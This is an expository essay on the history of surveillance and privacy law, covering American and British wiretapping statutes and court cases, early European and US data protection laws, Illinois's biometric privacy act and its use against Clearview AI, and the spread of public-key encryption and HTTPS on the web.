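Congress considered several bills against wiretapping after *Olmstead*, but the only one it passed, in 1933, was limited to Prohibition cases. The general ban came in section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, under which no person could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents without the sender's permission. The ban may have been partly an accident. The act was mainly meant to give a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission, authority over telephones and radio. Its drafters largely copied the clause on interception from a 1927 radio law, and members of Congress had not discussed wiretapping for two years.

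In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to uphold the convictions of a group of alcohol smugglers, arguing that Congress could not have meant to hamper its own detectives. Seven of the nine justices disagreed. They held that the words "no person" in the statute included federal agents, and that an agent who repeated a tapped conversation in court was divulging it. Justice George Sutherland objected in dissent that criminals could now plan kidnappings and murders by telephone, knowing that nobody could reveal their calls in court. In 1939, when the same smugglers appealed again, the Court also excluded evidence that agents had found by following up a tap.

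Federal agents kept tapping telephones anyway. The Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976), from a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, describes how they justified it. Justice Department lawyers concluded that officers broke the law only if they intercepted a call *and* divulged it outside the federal government. Under this reading, an agent could tap a telephone and tell his superiors what he heard, as long as prosecutors did not use it. In 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson told a congressman that any person, "with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires" and act on what he heard.

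Jackson disliked wiretapping and had banned it at the FBI in March 1940. President Franklin Roosevelt overruled him that May, allowing taps on people suspected of subversion, but asked him to keep them to a minimum and limit them to foreigners where possible. In 1946 a later Attorney General, Tom Clark, asked President Harry Truman to renew the order and left out the sentence containing those limits. Truman's aides noticed the omission four years later and drafted a correction, but the White House never issued it.

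The FBI conducted 519 wiretaps in 1945, all without a judge's warrant. Until 1965 nobody had to renew the approval for a tap, and some ran for years without review.

State police had even more freedom, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that state courts could use tapped conversations as evidence even though testifying about them broke federal law. In 1963, for example, police in Orlando, Florida, suspected a man named Lee of running an illegal lottery. They had the telephone company connect a neighbouring house to his party line and recorded his calls for more than a week. A Florida appeal court upheld his conviction, saying that no applicable state or federal statute made such evidence illegal.

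The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Lee v. Florida* (1968) and required state courts to exclude such recordings. The justices noted that research had found no reported prosecutions of law enforcement officers under section 605 since 1934, and only three of private individuals. This is not very surprising, since prosecutors would have had to charge the officers they relied on, the Justice Department itself read the statute as permitting most of the tapping, and the victims rarely knew about it.

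Private tapping was also common. In February 1955 an anonymous tip led detectives to an apartment on East 55th Street in Manhattan, where they found stolen equipment with direct lines into six of the city's largest telephone exchanges, covering 38th Street to 96th Street (Hochman, 2022, *When New York City Was a Wiretapper's Dream*). According to Hochman, as quoted in The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?*, private detectives in 1950s New York tapped more lines to catch cheating spouses than the police did to gather criminal evidence.

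In 1959 the lawyer Samuel Dash published *The Eavesdroppers*, a report on wiretapping across the country. Earlier investigators had tended to blame individual tappers or the weakness of the telephone system, but Dash blamed contradictory laws. His findings caused an outcry. Hochman told Smithsonian Magazine that such major scandals came only every ten to fifteen years, and that long periods of complacency in between helped surveillance persist.

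### What the Supreme Court required in 1967

The Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment to conversations in two cases in 1967. In *Berger v. New York*, it struck down a state law that let judges authorise eavesdropping for two months at a time. The law did not require the police to specify a crime or the conversations they wanted, to stop listening once they had heard them, or to tell the target afterwards.

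In *Katz v. United States*, FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth where Charles Katz was placing bets. Taft's reasoning in *Olmstead* would have allowed this because the agents never entered the booth. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and that someone who shuts the door of a booth and pays for a call may assume the conversation is private. It added that a judge could have approved exactly what the agents did if they had asked. The ruling ended *Olmstead* as a precedent, but the Court declined to decide whether the government needed a warrant in national security cases.

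Congress now had a fairly detailed list of what a lawful wiretap would require, and used it the following year in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed on 19 June 1968.

### How a Title III order works

A police officer cannot get a wiretap order alone. In a federal case, a senior Justice Department official must approve the application. In a state case, the chief prosecutor of the state or county must apply, and can do so only if the state has its own wiretap law. The application then goes to a judge.

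The judge must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in fact, to believe that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a crime on the act's list. The judge must also have reason to think that the suspect uses the telephone to be tapped and that the tap will pick up conversations about that crime. The applicant must explain why ordinary methods, such as informants and physical searches, have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.

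An order lasts for up to 30 days. The police can ask for extensions of the same length, but each time they have to apply again and report what they have heard so far. In an emergency they can start the tap before applying, as long as they apply within 48 hours. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities, telephone companies have had to help since 1970. A 1994 law also requires them to build networks that the police can tap.

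The officers must also "minimise" what they intercept. For example, if the suspect is discussing dinner with his mother, they should stop listening and check again a little later. Courts have enforced this rule loosely. In *Scott v. United States* (1978), agents recorded practically every call on a line, although only 40 per cent concerned drugs. The Supreme Court found their conduct reasonable because many of the other calls were short or ambiguous.

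When the tap ends, the judge seals the recordings. The people named in the order must normally receive notice within 90 days, though a judge can postpone it. Without notice, they could not challenge the tap. If the tap was illegal, no state or federal court or agency may accept the conversations or any evidence derived from them. The victim can sue for damages, and the tapper can go to prison for up to five years. A tap is legal without an order if one party to the call consents, unless that person means to use it for a crime or another wrong.

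The act also requires annual statistics. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 orders in 2025, roughly one for every 200,000 Americans. Federal judges approved 873 and state judges 862. The total for 2024 was 2,297, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). Part of the fall occurred because the Drug Enforcement Administration was clearing a backlog of old cases in 2024, but orders have also fallen over the longer term, from 4,148 in 2015.

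One wiretap order can affect many people. A federal tap in a California murder investigation intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days, and judges extended another order ten times, to a total of 330 days. The records are incomplete because prosecutors had not supplied data on 329 of the 1,735 orders when the figures were published.

### Did the 1968 act restrain the police or license them?

Hochman argues that Title III did as much to legalise police wiretapping as to restrict it. In 1967 Senator Edward Long of Missouri proposed a bill to ban nearly all wiretapping. Johnson had called for a ban that exempted only national security, and his Attorney General, Ramsey Clark, testified that wiretapping was "incompatible with a free society". The riots of that summer strengthened the bill's opponents. Senator John McClellan of Arkansas, a segregationist, led the campaign for police powers and said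 they would let officers bug meetings held by the Black activists Stokely Carmichael and H. Rap Brown. His provisions went into a large crime bill, which few legislators wanted to obstruct after Robert Kennedy's assassination.

As The Nation recounts Hochman's argument, state and federal warrants then each increased fivefold, and the public grew used to them. The share of Americans who approved of police surveillance with a warrant rose from 46 per cent in the late 1960s to nearly 70 per cent by 1974. In the 1980s the police turned to wiretaps for the war on drugs, which fell most heavily on Black communities.

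The case for Title III starts with how police tapped telephones before it. Officers made informal arrangements with the telephone companies, with no judge, time limit or record, and the target had almost no chance of finding out. The President's Commission on Law Enforcement thought the existing rules served neither privacy nor policing, and in 1967 it recommended a law like Title III over the dissent of some members. Title III gave police a lawful way to tap telephones and a reason to use it, because an illegal tap could now ruin a prosecution in any court. It also banned private tapping even if the tapper never disclosed what was said.

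The fivefold rise in warrants is weaker evidence for Hochman's argument than it seems, because it started from a very low base and nobody knows how many of the new warrants covered tapping that police would previously have done in secret. The totals also don't show whether people are now safer from official listening. The FBI's 519 taps in 1945 were about 3.7 per million Americans, compared with about 5 orders per million in 2025. But the 1945 figure excludes all tapping by local police, and the 2025 figure excludes foreign intelligence surveillance.

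His argument is stronger as a claim about the alternatives. The Supreme Court decided *Lee v. Florida* on 17 June 1968, two days before Johnson signed Title III. For those two days, illegally tapped calls were excluded from every American criminal court, and the police could not get a warrant that would make them admissible. Congress could have kept that rule and added penalties that somebody would enforce. Title III instead gave the police a new legal power, though it seriously restricted what they had actually been doing. Those who wanted no police tapping lost, but telephone users gained more protection than they had ever had in practice.

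Protection against private tappers probably improved less. Reason describes government enforcement after 1968 as lax, and manufacturers sold wiretap devices to consumers as "answering machines".

Title III also did not limit the President's national security powers, and the FBI continued to tap without warrants in national security cases. The Supreme Court barred this practice against purely domestic groups in 1972, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a special court to approve taps on foreign powers and their agents in the United States. In 1986 the Electronic Communications Privacy Act extended wiretap law to email, other data and mobile phone calls.

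### Britain

Britain had no statute on telephone tapping for more than a century after Bell's patent. The Post Office ran most of the telephone system and at first tapped lines for the police on its own authority, since nothing forbade it. From 1937 it required a warrant from the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for the police. This was only a policy, which the government could have changed without telling anyone.

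In 1978 James Malone, an antiques dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned that the police had listened to his calls. He sued and lost. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, reasoned much as Taft had fifty years earlier. The Post Office had tapped the line from its own premises, so nobody had trespassed on Malone's property, and English law contained no general right to privacy. Tapping was lawful because no law prohibited it. Despite ruling against Malone, Megarry said the subject cried out for legislation.

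The government still did not legislate. Malone took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in August 1984 that Britain had violated his right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that a democracy may need to tap telephones, but found that English law did not set out clearly enough when officials could do it. Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act within a year.

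The 1985 Act made unauthorised interception a crime and allowed warrants only for national security, serious crime and the country's economic well-being. But it was weaker than Title III in several ways. Ministers still issued the warrants, and judges had no part in approving them until Parliament changed the system in 2016. Targets received no notice, so they could complain to the new tribunal only if they already suspected a tap. The act also barred lawyers from asking in court whether a warranted tap had taken place. Title III excludes evidence to punish the police for breaking the rules, whereas the British act excluded it to keep their methods secret.

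### Counting from 1876, 1895 and 1946

The table gives the American lags in calendar years, counted from the invention of the telephone, the first known police taps, and the year when more than half of homes had a telephone.

| Countermeasure | Year | From 1876 | From 1895 | From 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bans telegraph interception | 1862 | −14 | −33 | −84 |
| State bans cover most Americans on paper (at the latest) | 1928 | 52 | 33 | −18 |
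| Section 605 | 1934 | 58 | 39 | −12 |
| *Katz* | 1967 | 91 | 72 | 21 |
| Title III | 1968 | 92 | 73 | 22 |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | 1978 | 102 | 83 | 32 |

Telephone ownership measures how many people could be overheard, whereas camera ownership measures how many could take a stranger's picture. Telephone companies and the police could tap lines long before most families had one. For harm by the police, 1895 is therefore the better start date, and 1946 is when the typical household became exposed.

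The choice of end date matters even more. Section 605, the first federal ban, passed in 1934, but almost nobody enforced it over the next 34 years, and it barely restrained the police. The count should therefore run to Title III in 1968, which gives a lag of 73 years from 1895 or 22 years from 1946. Counting to section 605 instead would give a lag of 39 years from 1895 and would put the law 12 years ahead of the 1946 start date.

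Britain took 109 years from 1876 to pass the 1985 Act, longer than the American lag. But British homes acquired telephones later, and about half had one by 1975. Counted from then, the lag was about ten years, less than half the American figure, although the Act gave telephone users much less protection than Title III did.

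## Has the law ever arrived before a surveillance technology became common?

Lawmakers responded late to cameras and telephones but have occasionally acted early. In 1970, when almost no household owned a computer, the German state of Hesse passed a law on computerised personal files. In 2008 Illinois restricted the scanning of faces, twelve years before most people heard of Clearview AI, a company that can identify strangers from photographs. Parts of both laws have lasted well, but each left out organisations that later became a large part of the problem.

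### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles proposed that the US government combine its agencies' statistics in one computerised centre to give researchers better data. Newspapers and members of Congress feared the centre would lead to a single government file on every citizen. After hostile hearings in 1966, the government never built the National Data Center.

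Critics worried mainly that computers would lower the cost of collecting information. A thorough paper dossier took clerks, cabinets and a lot of time, so officials compiled few of them. Ozer (2025), in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, describes how quickly civil liberties lawyers saw that computers would remove this obstacle. In 1968 John Pemberton, director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said that people could no longer rely on the inefficiency of governments and companies to protect them. At the same symposium, the law professor Arthur Miller predicted that falling computer costs would make it economical to collect far more information. He thought that nobody should collect certain sensitive kinds of information at all.

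The most influential book of the period was Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Warren and Brandeis had worried about publication, but a file can harm someone without being published. For example, a bank may refuse a loan because of a mistake in a credit file the applicant has never seen. Westin feared that officials would always find privacy less important "in this particular area" than their need for the information, though he did not expect anyone to attack privacy openly.

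The laws of the 1970s on computerised records came decades before most American families had a computer, but a few years after governments had most families on file. The first commercially successful personal computer, the Altair 8800, went on sale in 1975, and computers did not reach half of American homes until about 2000. But people did not need to own a computer to appear in a computerised file, and by the late 1960s the US tax authorities already kept most taxpayers' accounts on computer tape.

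### What the first data protection laws required

| Law | What it required | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1970 | Public authorities had to secure their computerised files and correct errors; an independent commissioner supervised them | Private companies and paper files |
| Sweden, 1973 | Public and private bodies needed a permit to keep a computerised register of people, who could ask to see their entries | Paper files; registers that the government or parliament had ordered needed no permit |
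| United States, 1974 | Federal agencies had to announce their record systems, show people their own records and consider corrections | Private companies, most state and local files, and foreigners without permanent residence |
| West Germany, 1977 | Federal agencies and private companies needed consent or a legal basis to store or pass on personal data | The initial collection of data, and journalists' own files |
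| France, 1978 | Public bodies needed formal approval for their files, and private ones had to declare theirs; people could see and correct their data | Direct access to security files, which people could check only through the regulator |
| Britain, 1984 | Organisations with computerised personal data had to register and follow eight principles | Paper files and data held for national security |

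The American law began with an advisory committee that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare convened in 1972. Its July 1973 report set out five principles of fair information practice. Nobody should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how its holder uses it, correct it, and stop the holder from using it for a new purpose without their consent. The holder must make sure the data are reliable and guard against misuse. Under these principles, a hospital patient could read her file, correct a wrong diagnosis, and stop the hospital from sending the file to her employer.

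The committee wanted the principles to apply to private companies as well as the government. Senator Sam Ervin, who had chaired eleven hearings on federal data banks, introduced a bill that covered both. Congress narrowed the bill to federal agencies and passed it as the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign.

The Privacy Act also has a large exception for "routine use". An agency may share a record without the person's consent if it has announced this kind of use in advance and considers it compatible with the reason for collecting the record. Ozer, who has campaigned for stronger laws at the ACLU, thinks the act was inadequate from the start. Her objection does not depend on her politics, because the agency that wants to share the data also writes the announcement.

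California's voters went further in November 1972, when they added to the state constitution a right to privacy that applies to both government and business. Ozer calls the amendment the last truly comprehensive privacy law in the United States.

### Why did Germany and Britain act at different times?

Governments across western Europe were buying similar computers, yet Britain legislated fourteen years after Hesse and seven years after the West German parliament. Schneider (2020), in *Recognising Information Privacy*, compared the reasons that German and British lawmakers gave for protecting personal information. She collected about 2,180 documents, including bills, parliamentary debates, committee reports and court judgments, and sorted the passages by the reasons they contained. She wanted to know which considerations lawmakers treated as good grounds for acting, and did not claim that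 these caused the laws.

She found three main kinds of reason. The first is what she calls legal antecedents, the rules and institutions a country already has. German judges had recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 1954, based on the guarantees of human dignity and the free development of one's personality. The federal parliament could also draw on the laws of Hesse and other states. British judges had no such constitutional text and refused to create a general right to privacy, so reformers depended on Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Lyon introduced a privacy bill in 1967, and two more bills had failed by 1970. Official committees reported in 1972 and 1978, but Britain still had no data protection act.

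Lawmakers in both countries also cited dystopian fiction, above all George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In December 1969 Lord Ritchie-Calder told the House of Lords that "1984 is already here". In 1984 itself, a speaker in the German parliament called it the "Orwell-year", and a British MP said that the data protection bill's principles could leave the country with nothing to fear from 1984. These references help explain why politicians took computer files seriously before many voters had suffered from them, but not why the two countries legislated at different times, since the British were quoting Orwell fifteen years before they passed a law.

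International pressure explains the timing better. In 1981 the Council of Europe, which is separate from what is now the EU, opened a data protection treaty for signature. British officials realised that other countries might refuse to send personal data to Britain if it had no adequate law, which would hurt its computer industry. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 1984, after fourteen years of domestic campaigns and committees had produced reports but no general law.

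This method is weakened by the fact that politicians do not always give their real reasons. A minister who has yielded to an industry lobby may prefer to talk about human dignity. Schneider acknowledges that officials edit such documents with an audience in mind, and she treats their explanations with some scepticism. But the timing also supports the trade explanation, since the British government acted soon after the treaty created a commercial risk. The comparison also supports Jones's argument that a technology does not determine the law that follows it. Two countries are too few to show how much each reason mattered.

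### From central files to the web

The early laws suited a time when computers were few and large. Sweden's regulator could review permit applications when most came from government departments, banks and insurers. Once office workers had computers on their desks, a customer list or a folder of letters could count as a register of people, and no agency could inspect them all. Sweden reduced its permit requirements in 1982 and replaced the act in 1998.

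German law changed after protests against a national census planned for 1983. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the census law and recognised people's right to decide who may collect and use their personal data. The judges reasoned that with modern data processing there is "no such thing as neutral information", because a computer can combine harmless details into a revealing profile. The ruling contributed to a major revision of the federal data protection act in 1990.

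By the time the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, differences between national laws had become a problem for trade within Europe. Companies could send data freely from a country with weak rules, but a regulator in a stricter country might block the transfer back. The directive required every member state to adopt similar rules by October 1998. Organisations needed a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to process personal data. The rules covered organised paper files as well as computer records, and normally barred transfers to countries outside the EU that lacked adequate protection.

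Legislators drafted most of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive before the web was in wide use. They had government and company databases in mind, but the wording was general enough to cover websites without amendment. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church, made a website that described her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. A court fined her for processing personal data without permission. The European Court of Justice held in 2003 that the directive applied to her page and that the mention of the injury counted as sensitive health information. The directive was perhaps too broad, since hardly anyone in 1995 had wanted to regulate gossip among church members.

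The directive also had weaknesses that better wording could not fix. Each parliament wrote its own version, and some were late. Germany did not finish revising its federal act until 2001, after the European Commission had begun proceedings against it. Fines were often small, and American internet companies disputed whether European law applied to them at all. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced these national versions with one text. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

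The data protection principles of the 1970s have lasted much better than the permits and registers used to enforce them. The GDPR still lets people see and correct their data, limits new uses of it and requires security, as the American committee proposed in 1973. These principles survived because they cover what an organisation does with information, whatever machine it uses. The permits and registers failed because their designers assumed that few organisations would have a computer.

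The European lag was short or even negative. The October 1998 deadline came roughly eight years before half of the EU's homes were online, so most Europeans had formal protection before the web was common. Their protection in practice is harder to date, because a right to see one's file is of limited use to someone who does not know the file exists, and a person browsing the web may deal with hundreds of companies in a week.

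### Illinois and a bankrupt fingerprint company

The Illinois law grew out of the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers at Jewel-Osco grocery stores around Chicago pay by placing a finger on a scanner. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2023), the bankruptcy left legislators worried about what would happen to the shoppers' fingerprint data, which can't be replaced the way a stolen bank card can.

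Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye or of "hand or face geometry". Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. It may not sell the data. It must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

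In listing their reasons for the act, the legislators admitted that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known." Collingridge thought this kind of ignorance made early control difficult. Illinois dealt with it by requiring consent for any use, so its legislators did not need to predict which uses would be harmful.

Anyone whose rights a company has violated can sue and, if they win, receive legal fees plus at least $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Fixed sums matter because people can rarely put a price on the loss of a face scan, and few lawyers would take a case worth a few dollars. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed that people could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

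The law's first major test came in 2015, when Illinois users sued Facebook, which had been analysing faces in users' photographs since late 2010 to suggest who was in them. Facebook settled for $650 million. Biometric Update's *BIPA one step closer to seeing its first major change since 2008* reports that this came to about $400 a person and counts more than 2,000 lawsuits under the act since 2018. Google later settled for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

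Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but allowed only the state's attorney general to sue. None did so until 2022, when Texas sued Facebook's owner, Meta, which agreed to pay $1.4 billion two years later. A single official could evidently win more than thousands of private claimants, but the first suit came thirteen years after the law passed.

The right to sue also exposed companies to very large claims. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that a company broke the law anew with every scan. A worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint for 250 days could then, in theory, claim $500,000 for negligence alone. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to at most one payment for repeated scans by the same method. According to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, a federal appeals court decided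 in April 2026 that the limit also covers lawsuits already under way when the amendment passed. Employers must still obtain consent, but they now risk paying much less if they don't.

### What the early law did about Clearview

Clearview AI copies photographs from social media and other public websites, measures the faces and stores the results. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger receives other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The *New York Times* brought the company to wide attention in January 2020. The National Law Review puts Clearview's database at more than 60 billion images.

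The Illinois law already covered much of this, since Clearview had asked nobody for consent. The ACLU and several community groups sued within months. Clearview objected that the act excludes photographs, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of AI lawsuits. The argument had some basis in the text, but the act does cover scans of face geometry, and a judge refused to dismiss the case. Clearview settled in May 2022. The ACLU reports that the settlement permanently bans the company from offering its database to most businesses and other private customers nationwide. It also barred sales to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

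Illinois has fewer than 4 per cent of the country's people, so in terms of national coverage its act is only a first response. The settlement still protects other Americans from most private use of this database, but it does not stop another company from building a similar one with photographs from states with weaker laws.

A settlement in a separate class action offered more to people protected by a specific law. According to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), the people in the database would have shared the value of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, then about $52 million. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The judges accepted that Illinois residents had the strongest claims, but they cancelled the settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody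 had separately represented the people receiving a single share. They sent the case back to the lower court.

The largest gap in the law is government use. In 2008 the Illinois Senate approved a version of the bill that also covered public agencies, though with broad exemptions for policing. The Illinois General Assembly removed agencies from the final act and exempted contractors working for them. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors, so the exemptions largely cover its main remaining business. The act also doesn't cover police forces that connect AI to their own cameras. A lower court noted that Clearview's database has helped to solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused. Those benefits hardly justify leaving police use without rules.

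Broader laws have also been hard to enforce against Clearview. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. In mid-2025 Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reported that Clearview had neither paid the fine nor deleted the data. Although the Illinois act covers only one American state and the GDPR covers every EU country, Illinois claimants could sue Clearview in its home country, where a court could enforce the result.

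The Illinois law came two years before Facebook's use of face recognition in 2010 and twelve years before Clearview's exposure in 2020. These lead times apply only to private companies and Illinois residents.

### The missing federal law

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular industries and kinds of data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of October 1970, the same month as Hesse's law, gave people rights over their credit files. Later acts covered medical records and children's online data. An American may therefore have a federal right to correct her credit report but no general federal right to correct the profile an advertising company has compiled from her web browsing.

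About twenty states have filled part of this gap with general consumer privacy laws. Ozer criticises most American privacy laws for relying on "notice and choice", under which a company publishes a policy and people can agree or refuse. She argues that this leaves individuals to negotiate with companies they often cannot avoid, and would prefer limits on what companies may collect. Arthur Miller called for such limits in 1968. The case for notice and choice is that it lets people accept uses they value without a regulator deciding for them, but this requires them to understand what they are accepting.

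Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cited the proposed Online Privacy Act of 2026 as part of a continuing debate. The federal government has followed some version of the 1973 principles since the Privacy Act, but more than fifty years after the committee proposed an equivalent federal duty for private companies, they still have none in general.

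## How long did encryption take to reach ordinary users, and how did governments respond?

Data protection laws limit what organisations may do with the information they hold. Encryption protects information earlier, while it is being sent, by scrambling it so that an interceptor cannot read it. It works as well against a foreign spy agency, which privacy commissioners cannot fine, as against a neighbour.

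Encryption spread slowly as a defence. Two American researchers published the central idea in 1976, but most web browsing on desktop computers had no encryption until about 2016, and most email still has no end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo. Police forces saw encryption as a threat because it hides criminals' conversations along with everyone else's. Governments responded unusually early. The White House proposed its first countermeasure in 1993, when very few ordinary people encrypted anything.

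### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key for scrambling and unscrambling them. Armies could send keys by courier, but that would have been impractical for a shop with a million customers it had never met.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed a solution in their 1976 paper *New Directions in Cryptography*. Each person would have a public key, which anyone could use to lock a message, and a matching private key, the only key that could unlock it. This is like a bank giving away open padlocks and keeping the only key to them.

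They also described how two people can create a shared secret while an eavesdropper listens to everything. Suppose Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Ann secretly picks 6, works out 5⁶, and sends Ben the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 8. Ben secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵, and sends Ann 19. Ann then raises 19 to the power of 6, Ben raises 8 to the power of 15, and both take the remainder again. They both get 2, because each has in effect computed 5 to the power of 6 × 15. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. With numbers this small, she could find the secret ones by trial and error. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that search would take far too long on any ordinary computer.

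In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method of public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient can decrypt. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered equivalent methods a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997.

The method's one serious gap is that Ann cannot tell whether a number came from Ben or from an impostor between them. Websites deal with this using certificates, in which an organisation that browsers trust (a certificate authority) vouches that a key belongs to a particular site. Getting those certificates later became one of the main obstacles to encrypting the web.

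When someone reads Gmail in a café, encryption between her laptop and Google keeps other customers from reading her mail, but Google can read it and can give it to police who have a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, the company carrying the message has no readable copy to give them. Governments have therefore accepted encrypted web pages much more easily than end-to-end encrypted messages.

### The web, from credit cards to everything

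Early web pages travelled over HTTP, an unencrypted protocol that let anyone between the browser and the website copy a credit card number. Netscape, which made the leading browser, developed an encrypted version, HTTPS, in 1994 and 1995 so that people could shop online. *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018), a blog post by a Google employee, reports that in July 1995 Netscape charged $1,495 for a basic web server program and $5,000 for one that could handle card payments securely.

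For the next decade most people thought of HTTPS as something for payments. A 2005 guide said that most message boards sent passwords unencrypted, and advised readers to use a different password for their bank. Around the same time, three of the five largest American banks put login forms on unencrypted home pages. The forms sent passwords encrypted, but an attacker could alter the page on its way to the customer so that the password went elsewhere.

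American export rules also slowed the spread of encryption. They classed strong encryption with weapons, so Netscape gave foreign customers a browser with weaker 40-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one of these keys in eight days with about 120 workstations. The United States lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000. Export rules explain only part of the delay, because American shops could use strong encryption with American customers throughout the 1990s and still confined it mostly to payment pages. The web stayed mostly unencrypted for another sixteen years after the rules changed.

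Worries about speed lasted longer. When Gmail added a setting to always use HTTPS in July 2008, Google left it off because encryption could slow mail down, and suggested it for people who used wifi in coffee shops, airports and college dorms. In January 2010 Google turned it on for everyone, making it a default protection, meaning one that works without the user having to set it up. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, reported that year that encryption used less than 1 per cent of the processing power on the company's front-line servers. This made it harder for other large companies to argue convincingly that encryption took too much computing power.

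In October 2010 a programmer named Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. Many sites at the time encrypted only the login page. After a user logged in, the site gave her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identified her, which the browser sent back unencrypted with every click. On an open wifi network, Firesheep collected these cookies and listed their owners. Double-clicking a name opened that person's Facebook or Twitter account. Specialists had known about the weakness for years, but Firesheep let people without technical skills exploit it.

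Facebook offered HTTPS throughout the site three months later and Twitter two months after that, but users had to turn it on in their settings. Most people don't change settings like these. Facebook said in January 2011 that it hoped to make HTTPS the default, began doing so in North America in November 2012, and finished in July 2013.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had by then begun leaking documents that showed how much internet traffic the agency collected. *History of HTTPS Usage* credits the leaks with changing what technical people expected of the web. Before June 2013 they mostly thought sites should encrypt sensitive pages, and afterwards many wanted to encrypt everything. That is one engineer's impression, but some dates support it. Wikipedia's operators said in August 2013 they would speed up their work on HTTPS because the NSA seemed to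 be targeting the site. Yahoo promised encrypted mail in October and delivered it in January 2014. Facebook's switch is weaker evidence because it began seven months before the first leak.

Until the early 2010s, people who ran small websites usually needed a separate internet address for each site to offer HTTPS, because the server had to present a certificate before it knew which site the visitor wanted. Engineers published a fix in 2003, but site owners could not rely on it while many visitors used Windows XP or old Android phones that did not support it. The share of Android devices without support fell from 41 per cent in July 2013 to 6 per cent in July 2015.

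Certificates were the last big obstacle. They usually cost money, and a website's owner had to apply for one, install it correctly and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, made certificates free and automated most of the work. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt tells it to put a particular file on the site, and if the file appears, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The same program renews the certificate. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.

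Browser makers could then press the remaining sites to encrypt, since their owners could now afford to. They restricted new features to encrypted pages. In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser began to mark unencrypted pages that collected passwords or card numbers as "not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted sites.

The final step was to warn people before they reached an unencrypted site. Chrome had offered this as an option since 2022 (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*). In October 2025, Google promised to turn it on for everybody a year later, with Chrome 154 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). Google kept to that schedule, announcing on 21 October 2026 that the protection now covered all users by default (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure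 HTTP Connections*). Chrome now asks the user's permission before opening an unencrypted public site.

### How much of the web is encrypted?

Firefox users loaded about 39 per cent of their pages over HTTPS at the start of 2016 and about 80 per cent a decade later, with nearly all of the rise coming before 2020. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* puts the share in Chrome higher, at 95 to 99 per cent in 2020, after which it levelled off.

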